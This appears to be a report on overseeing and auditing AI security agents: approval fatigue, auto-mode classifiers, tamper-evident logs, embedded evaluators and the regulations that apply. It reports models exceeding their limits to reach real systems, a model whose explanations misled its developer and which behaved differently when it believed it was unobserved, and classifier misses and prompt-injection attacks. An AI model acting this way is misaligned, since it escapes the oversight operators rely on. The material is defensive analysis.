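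Security analysts are experts doing their own jobs, which gives some reason for optimism about human approval, but few experiments have tested them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes analysts overwhelmed by alerts of inconsistent quality, with too little context to judge them. It finds little research on how a tool's displayed confidence affects which alerts analysts pass on for further investigation.

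Adding a second person may not help much. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as pilots working alone. Pilots did better when researchers told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Holding people responsible for the result also helped in other simulator studies.

### Why approval becomes a habit

Coding agents provide the best evidence on people who approve a machine's actions. The widely repeated figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests comes from Anthropic's account of auto mode. The company doesn't explain how it counted. Anthropic gave a figure of 97% in its August announcement of the new default setting.

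A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

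The testers knew nothing in the practice project was theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people do this badly. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain by a lack of stakes, and it fits the idea that repetition wears down attention.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than the others, so awareness alone doesn't prevent it. The data are self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative.

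Human approval protects less when requests are too frequent or hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

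Letting users set standing rules can reduce the number of approval requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and the third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

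The rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, about 40%, compared with roughly 60% for action-by-action approval and 54% for the automatic reviewer. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them, and they approved most of those requests.

The group that had to approve or refuse every action did far better than Anthropic's testers. The two studies used different people and tasks, and how often a refusal was needed probably matters a lot. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study deserved one, while Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

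### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, the setting that Friendly Fire got past. In this mode, Claude Code allows harmless actions, such as reading a file, without any check. It also allows edits inside the project, because the user can review and undo them. It sends every other action to a classifier, which is another language model.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Text planted in that material therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a misguided agent's explanations can't influence its decision. A fast filter first flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage with more reasoning reviews only those. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

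Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to steal data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also makes the classifier miss more real dangers. The formula for alarms explains why Anthropic accepted this trade-off. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 1% of the fast filter's blocks would be justified, compared with about 17% for the two stages together. At the 1% rate, users would probably switch the classifier off.

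The 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Later tests gave better results. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with invented cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The classifier contributed little to that last result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without any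 safeguards. The attacks were also prepared in advance against an older model.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* covers a study by Ji and colleagues, who tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous situations earlier in 2026. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, many of which were edits to project files, which the classifier never sees. The study used an older version and situations chosen to be difficult, while Anthropic's 11% comes from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Everyday performance probably falls between the two figures.

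As of November 12, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Security agents often make such changes, so their operators can't leave approval entirely to auto mode's classifier.

They can, however, ask people less often and about more important things. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests for single actions, but 39% of the overall plans the agent presents. A hospital could let its agent read logs and gather evidence inside a sandbox without asking, and require a person's approval only before it locks an account or changes a system that patients depend on.

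## What can an audit find out?

An audit compares an AI security tool's records, components or behaviour with a stated standard. Suppose a hospital's AI agent asks to lock a nurse's account at 3 a.m. and an analyst approves. The next day, someone has to work out whether that was right. The standard could be a rule that the analyst must see the evidence before approving a lock, and the records can show what the agent and the analyst did. An audit of components checks whether the software and model files are the ones the vendor made. An audit of behaviour tests how the agent acts in situations the hospital hasn't met yet.

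### What a log needs

Staff need six pieces of information to reconstruct the lock.

| Log field | In the nurse's case | What staff can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The alert and every record the agent read | Whether planted text misled the agent |
| Model version | The exact model, its instructions and its settings | Whether a recent update changed its behaviour |
| Tool call | The command to lock the account | What the agent tried to do |
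| Permission | The credential and the rule that let the command run | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |
| Approver | The analyst's name and what was on the screen | Who answers for the decision, and what they knew |
| Result | The account system's reply | Whether the lock took effect |

Staff can't fill a gap in the log later by running the agent again. The AI Now Institute points out that Anthropic doesn't guarantee identical outputs from its models even at their least random setting, and that vendors may change their systems in the meantime. The log therefore has to record the model's inputs and outputs at the time.

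It should also keep the model's explanations, but only as evidence of what the model wrote. These explanations can mislead people, as Mythos 5's at first misled Anthropic.

The agent's harness should write the log, because a planted instruction could make the model leave something out of a log it wrote itself. Even a separate logging system needs protection. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and keeping them secure, and found several new vulnerabilities.

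### Making changes visible

An intruder who reaches the log may try to edit it. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. Each entry e_i gets the hash

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i),

where h_{i−1} is the previous entry's hash and ‖ joins the two texts end to end. Every hash therefore depends on all the entries before it.

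Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and the intruder rewrites entry 400. An auditor who recalculates the hashes from the beginning gets a different value at entry 400 and sees that it was changed. But the intruder can also recalculate hashes 400 to 1,000, which takes less than a second, and the altered log will then look consistent. To expose this, the hospital has to regularly send the newest hash to a place the intruder can't write to, such as another company's server. If it sent out hash 600, the auditor will see that it doesn't match the rewritten log. The intruder can still rewrite or delete, undetected, anything added since the hospital last sent a hash.

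The chain can't reveal entries that nobody wrote. If the intruder switches off logging for ten minutes, the next entry links to the last one before the gap, and every hash is correct. If the harness writes an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, an auditor can notice a long gap. The auditor can also find missing entries by comparing the log with another system's records, for example when the account system recorded a lock that the agent's log doesn't mention. False entries are harder to detect, because the chain preserves them in the same way as true ones.

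Logs like these hold a lot of personal information, and the hospital may have to delete some of it, but deleting an entry would break the chain. The hospital can instead keep the nurse's details in a separate file and log only a hash of those details combined with a random value. It can then delete the file and the random value without breaking the chain.

A customer may also not want its AI provider to keep any of its data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This protects privacy, but if the monitoring misses misuse, the provider probably can't go back and look for it.

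### Searching the records

After learning that its models might have reached real systems during security exercises, Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept, which record each model's inputs, reasoning and actions. The first search covered about 141,000 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic used an AI agent for the search because there were so many runs and it wanted to disclose quickly.

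That search found three incidents but missed the fourth, which was in a set of runs that also had internet access. Gathering transcripts for METR in August led Anthropic to notice those runs before METR had read anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

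This is much stronger evidence than the first search, but the first stage set aside about 98% of the transcripts, so Claude never reviewed them. A filter for web addresses is suitable for checking whether a model reached the internet, but it could miss damage that a model did inside the company's own network.

Finding all four known incidents is also a weak test of the search. A search that catches each incident independently with probability r catches all four with probability r⁴, which is 5% when r is about 47%, so a search that misses half of all incidents could still have found these four. The test is weaker still because the designers knew what the four looked like.

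Staff could test the search by planting invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many it recovered. This would be more informative than reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts. If staff read 3,000 and found no incidents, the 3/n rule would put the rate below 0.1%, but that would still allow for up to 472,000 transcripts containing incidents among the 472 million.

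An audit's findings also depend on the reviewer. Anthropic tested whether several of its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably, and the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 case relies on the model's reasoning, so an auditor who reads an agent's actions before its explanations is less likely to miss such a case.

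### Checking the components

Records are little use if the hospital isn't running the tool it thinks it is. A component list, often called a software bill of materials, names every library in a product and its version. For an AI tool, it should also name the underlying model and the sources of training data. The AI Now Institute lists a 2026 supply-chain attack that compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. A company with component lists could search them for the library on the same day, instead of asking each vendor.

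A list of components can't show that they are genuine. To let others check this, the maker can calculate the hash of a finished file and sign it with a private key, a secret number that only the maker holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The method works for model files as well as programs, and the check would reveal whether someone had altered a model on a download site.

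A signature proves nothing about what the maker put into the file. If poisoned training data gave a detector a backdoor without the vendor's knowledge, the vendor would still sign it. An attacker may also tamper with software before it is signed. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders added malicious code to the company's network-monitoring software while it was being built. The company then signed the software and sent it to thousands of customers.

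Attackers also target security products in this way. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a popular open-source program that scans software for known flaws. They also moved most of the version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy during automated builds, so projects that asked for an old version received code that stole passwords and keys. Projects that had specified the add-on by its hash kept getting the old code, because changing the code changes its hash.

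An auditor can go further and rebuild a program from its source code, then compare the hashes of the two versions. This would probably have exposed the Friendly Fire attack, where the harmful program came with harmless source code that didn't match it. This check works only if the auditor can reproduce the maker's tools and settings, since small differences in them change the hash even of a program that matches its source code.

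Auditors can't realistically check a large model by training it again, because that would cost far too much and tiny differences in the order of calculations would produce different weights anyway. They have to rely on the developer's records of what went into the training. A hospital that uses a model over the internet can't even calculate the file's hash, because it never has the file, so it has to trust the provider about which version answered.

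### Letting outsiders in

Genuine components can still behave badly, as Mythos 5 did, so someone has to examine behaviour too. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that earlier research by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model may therefore get too favourable an impression of it. Transcripts of training and internal use are harder for a model to fake.

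Those transcripts belong to the developers, so outsiders depend on the terms they can negotiate. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the same in September, and both companies had signed a White House agreement on outside assessment. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

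Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

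Three of the arrangements have the most detailed published terms. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, gives METR's terms at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's publication terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
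| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December, with staff OpenAI approves |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable | OpenAI decides on requests for more, and Transluce will publish the answers |
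| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

All three evaluators can tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions, but METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

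Before OpenAI fired him, Tomek Korbak was its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak has a grievance against the company, but Transluce's description of its access supports him on this point.

Some of OpenAI's conditions could hide the problems an auditor is there to find. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Employees often know about problems that nobody has written down, and these are the hardest to establish independently. METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's four incidents has a more generous rule that lets employees share confidential information with METR.

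The other condition is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Under a similar rule, an evaluator who found the incidents involving Anthropic's internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 couldn't have told the public about them. The full findings still go to OpenAI's overseers on a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Anthropic's other evaluators don't get METR's terms. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. A buyer who reads that independent experts reviewed a model should ask which tier they were in.

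### Redactions in practice

An evaluator's right to publish is less useful if the company can remove evidence from the report. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report, cites two people who said that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full texts. The companies fear losing trade secrets, but a trade secret can also be evidence of risk.

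METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It lists the kinds of evidence they could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. METR's assessment began before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

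Audit reports don't always need heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR found that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November report was about what was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to a trade secret. Reports on whether an agent obeys its limits may need fewer cuts.

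Access to a company's internal data can change an outsider's conclusions, even when readers can't see all the evidence. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data. It agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they know that it disagreed with the company.

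Small teams can examine only a little of what a large developer produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but Krell notes that large banks get whole teams and have decades of established procedure. He would still rather have the six than nobody. His objection is strongest when evaluators report finding no problems, because they may not have examined the part that had one.

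The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

Evaluators with access to several developers' secrets also become targets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, and has since spent more on security.

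None of these evaluators will examine a particular hospital's installation. Their findings may show that a model tends to exceed its limits, but whether it can do so on the hospital's network depends on the credentials and tools the hospital gave it.

### Flaws that no bounty covers

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report security flaws. It attracts far more people than an embedded team and rewards them for results instead of hours, but participants look mainly for the flaws the company pays for. IT Brief New Zealand explains that traditional bounties focus on software flaws such as failed login checks or exposed data. A model that follows a plausible note in a stranger's file may have no such flaw, since every program involved is working as intended.

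Friendly Fire fell into this gap because neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's disclosure policy covered it. The AI Now Institute still offered to help both companies reproduce the attack. A memory error in Claude Code or Codex that let an attacker run code in the same way would have been a clear case for a bounty.

OpenAI has separate channels for reporting AI safety problems and ordinary vulnerabilities, including a public one for failures in model behaviour. For ordinary vulnerabilities, it aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks the finder not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. That request is reasonable when a fix is coming, but if the company decides that the product is working as designed, secrecy only keeps customers from protecting themselves.

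Researchers at the security firm Darktrace showed that an attacker who has stolen a developer's Claude credentials can control Claude Code remotely through ordinary features of Anthropic's platform. In Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026), Darktrace's Tim Bazalgette says the firm told Anthropic as a courtesy, "because there's no vulnerability to disclose". He calls these features trade-offs between capability and exposure. A vendor has no patch to announce for such findings, so customers tend to learn of them only if the researchers publish them.

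## What do laws and official guidance require?

Since 2023, governments have published several standards that auditors can use to assess AI security tools, but most are voluntary and none is specific to these tools. The EU's AI Act, the main binding law on AI, leaves many such tools out of its strictest category. A hospital that buys one therefore has to work out which rules bind the vendor, which bind the hospital, and which are only advice.

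### The 2023 guidelines and what followed

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 16 other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines are for providers, meaning organisations that develop an AI system or release one under their own name. They are voluntary and cover all machine learning, so they apply to detectors, analyst assistants and security agents. The agencies argue that providers should take responsibility for their customers' security, because users usually can't see enough of a product to judge its risks.

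They divide the work into four stages:

- **Design:** the provider considers what could happen if the model is compromised, and limits the actions it can trigger.
- **Development:** it checks its suppliers and documents its training data, the system's limits and the ways it might fail.
- **Deployment:** it releases the system only after "appropriate and effective" security tests, such as red teaming, and gives customers high-quality audit logs at no extra charge.
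- **Operation:** it watches for changes in the system's behaviour, logs inputs as far as privacy law allows, and treats major updates like new versions.

The advice on logs is specific enough for a buyer to put into a contract. The advice on testing is much looser. It sets no number of attacks and doesn't require testers to adapt them, so a vendor that tried 300 prepared messages could reasonably claim to have followed it. The guidelines' definition of AI also excludes rule-based systems, so they wouldn't have covered the faulty CrowdStrike update, although it went to the same program as the company's AI models.

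In January 2025 the UK government turned much of this advice into a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, with 13 principles for developers and the organisations that run AI systems. The code is also voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers shall test a system's security before release, and should use independent testers. An AI system shall have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and its operator shall log system and user actions. The European standards body ETSI then based a standard, EN 304 223, on the code. No law obliges a vendor to follow that standard, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

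### Keeping agents to low-risk tasks

CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents on May 1, 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It gives voluntary advice to the developers, vendors and operators of agents, and describes five kinds of risk:

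| Kind of risk | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits the broad access of the agent that uses it |
| Design and configuration | An agent checks its permissions once, at start-up, and relies on the answer after it has gone out of date |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise a server's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
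| Structural | One agent invents a fact, and other agents accept it and act on it |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a decision, and nobody can tell which of them caused the mistake |

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out, and running agents in environments where they can't write to logs.

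The agencies also recommend that each agent have its own identity and short-lived credentials, and that no agent be able to change its own privileges. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person has to approve an action. For auditing, the agencies want a record of tool calls, decisions and privilege changes, which people review with the help of automated analysis. For testing, they recommend red teaming, sandbox trials and checks at several levels of autonomy. They also admit that gaps in current methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

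That admission helps explain the agencies' most restrictive advice, to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out most work in a security operations centre, where even an agent that only reads logs handles sensitive data. But the agencies also tell organisations to require a person's approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents only did low-risk tasks. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and adding access and autonomy in phases, so the rule is probably best read as a starting point. The Australian agency separately promotes AI for cyber defence, which fits that reading.

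### NIST's unfinished profile

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile comes closest to being written for AI security tools. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) considers how AI affects each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. It covers three areas: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for defence ("Defend"), and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). An AI security tool falls under both Secure and Defend, because the hospital has to protect the tool and also uses it to protect itself.

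Each outcome has a priority from 1, the highest, to 3, which can differ between areas. Understanding legal duties, including those on privacy and civil liberties, has priority 3 under "Secure" but priority 1 under "Defend". Defensive tools should handle logs in line with rules on consent, permitted uses of the data and combining it with other data. Audits should show that the tool complies with the law and address whether anyone can explain its decisions.

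The paper suggests guarding against manipulation and invented answers with human checks and a confidence threshold that tells staff when an output is reliable enough to act on. The Kenwood High School alert, which reportedly had a 90% rating, shows why someone would first have to check how often such ratings are right.

The profile is voluntary for private organisations and isn't finished. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on the December 2025 draft. NIST planned to release the next draft in 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no newer version. The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", because a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to use that term in place of "AI". Documents from before the change keep their old names.

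The profile describes outcomes, and a related project will supply the controls, or specific safeguards. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned sets of controls, most of which correspond to kinds of AI security tool. The set for predictive AI would suit detectors, and the one for assistants would suit analyst assistants. Two more cover single agents and groups of agents, and the fifth is for developers. The most recent draft, from January 2026, is an annotated outline for predictive AI, so the riskiest tools still have no set of controls.

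### Which tools does the EU AI Act cover?

The AI Act is binding, but most of its detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and systems used for listed purposes, including recruitment, managing workers, policing and running critical infrastructure.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Where appropriate, its provider must guard against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes (evasion) and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't named, but planted text that misleads a model fits the wording about inputs designed to cause mistakes. Other articles require automatic logging and human oversight. An organisation that uses the system must assign competent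 people to oversee it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties don't apply to many AI security tools. AI used in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk if it is a "safety component", but a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law) excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A water company's intrusion detector would therefore not count as high-risk, although a successful attack on the company could endanger people. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's draft guidelines follow the recital. The Act also makes exceptions for software that detects financial fraud and, in another recital, for biometric systems used only for cybersecurity.

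An amendment in 2026 gave vendors more influence over whether their products count as having a safety function. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the provider determines that purpose. A vendor that describes its product as cybersecurity software therefore has a good argument that it has no safety function. The argument is weaker if the software also monitors water pressure for dangerous changes, because it then isn't solely for cybersecurity.

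A tool can still be high-risk because of how it affects people, and the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Software that scores each employee as a possible insider threat might well qualify, particularly if managers use the scores in disciplinary decisions. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that the draft guidelines interpret the employment category broadly. The Act exempts some listed systems if they do only minor or preparatory work, but never if they profile people. Profiling means using personal data to assess someone's behaviour or other traits, which includes user-behaviour analysis.

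If a European school used the gun detector at Kenwood High School, it would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. The education category covers software that looks for prohibited behaviour during tests, but not software that looks for weapons in a car park, and schools aren't on the Act's list of critical infrastructure. The biometric category doesn't obviously apply either, because the software looks for objects.

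Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited the untargeted scraping of facial images and, with narrow exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools, whatever the tool is called. An employer that bought software to identify disloyal employees from angry facial expressions would be taking a considerable risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

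### Later dates and missing standards

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. According to Legal 500, the Act will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities face a separate rule. A vendor could therefore sell an employee-monitoring tool to a private company in November 2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules for years, although frequent retraining may soon count as a significant design change.

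Late standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has formally adopted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Following ETSI's EN 304 223 may be good practice, but it doesn't give a provider this presumption. Until a cybersecurity standard arrives, nobody can say with much confidence how many adaptive attacks an "appropriate" test should include.

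### Security products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will cover more AI security tools than the AI Act does. It applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most commercial software and connected devices, whether or not they use AI. It classes antivirus software and systems that collect and analyse security logs as "important" products, whose makers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply approved standards. Intrusion detection systems are in a stricter class that always needs an outside assessment. An assistant that runs entirely as an online service probably falls outside the law, unless it is part of a product that the customer installs.

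Manufacturers have to test their products' security regularly, protect them against unauthorised access and record relevant internal activity. They also have to list each product's components, collect only the data it needs, and supply security updates. Under the law as adopted, most of these duties apply from December 11, 2027. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting starts earlier, on September 11, 2026, and manufacturers have to send a first warning within 24 hours.

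The reporting duty could matter a lot for prompt injection. The law defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A security agent that runs commands from a stranger's file seems to have such a weakness, even if every program works as its maker intended. Friendly Fire fell outside both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for reporting flaws. But if attackers used such a method against a product the law covers, its maker would find it harder to convince a regulator that the method didn't exploit a vulnerability.

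Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but its provider must still meet those on accuracy and robustness. The AI Act sets no accuracy requirement for a malware detector that isn't high-risk. EU product law will therefore require the maker to protect the detector from intruders, but not to show how much malware it catches or how many harmless files it deletes.

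### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both the hospital and the vendor, and has no exemption for security tools. Network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The hospital would struggle to justify reading everyone's messages if it could catch as many intruders using less intrusive records. The hospital also has to test its security measures regularly, restrict who can see the data, and be able to show that it complies. Large-scale monitoring of staff will usually require a written assessment of the risks to them before it starts.

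Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then normally have a human step in, give their own account and contest the result. Locking a nurse's account for ten minutes probably isn't significant enough, but dismissing her because of an alarm would be, and blocking a customer's payment for days might be. The GDPR can therefore protect a bank's customer where the AI Act makes an exception for fraud detection.

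An organisation can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person approve an AI tool's output. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a detector's score if managers nearly always follow it, so automation bias could create legal problems as well as practical ones.

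### Voluntary commitments in the United States

US guidance on agents became more specific after models attacked real systems during tests. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The practices are for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but according to the document they may also suit organisations that use such agents. A company that runs a security agent for days at a time would be a likely example.

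The agencies recommend several practices that address what went wrong in the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Instructions should state the task's scope and limits. Network access should pass through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. Operators should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any misconfiguration, and should have a quick way to stop them. The agencies also want organisations to record near misses, rehearse their response, and notify affected parties and the government. They recommend working with independent auditors and having both people and AI test the controls before relying on them. AI should do this testing only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems.

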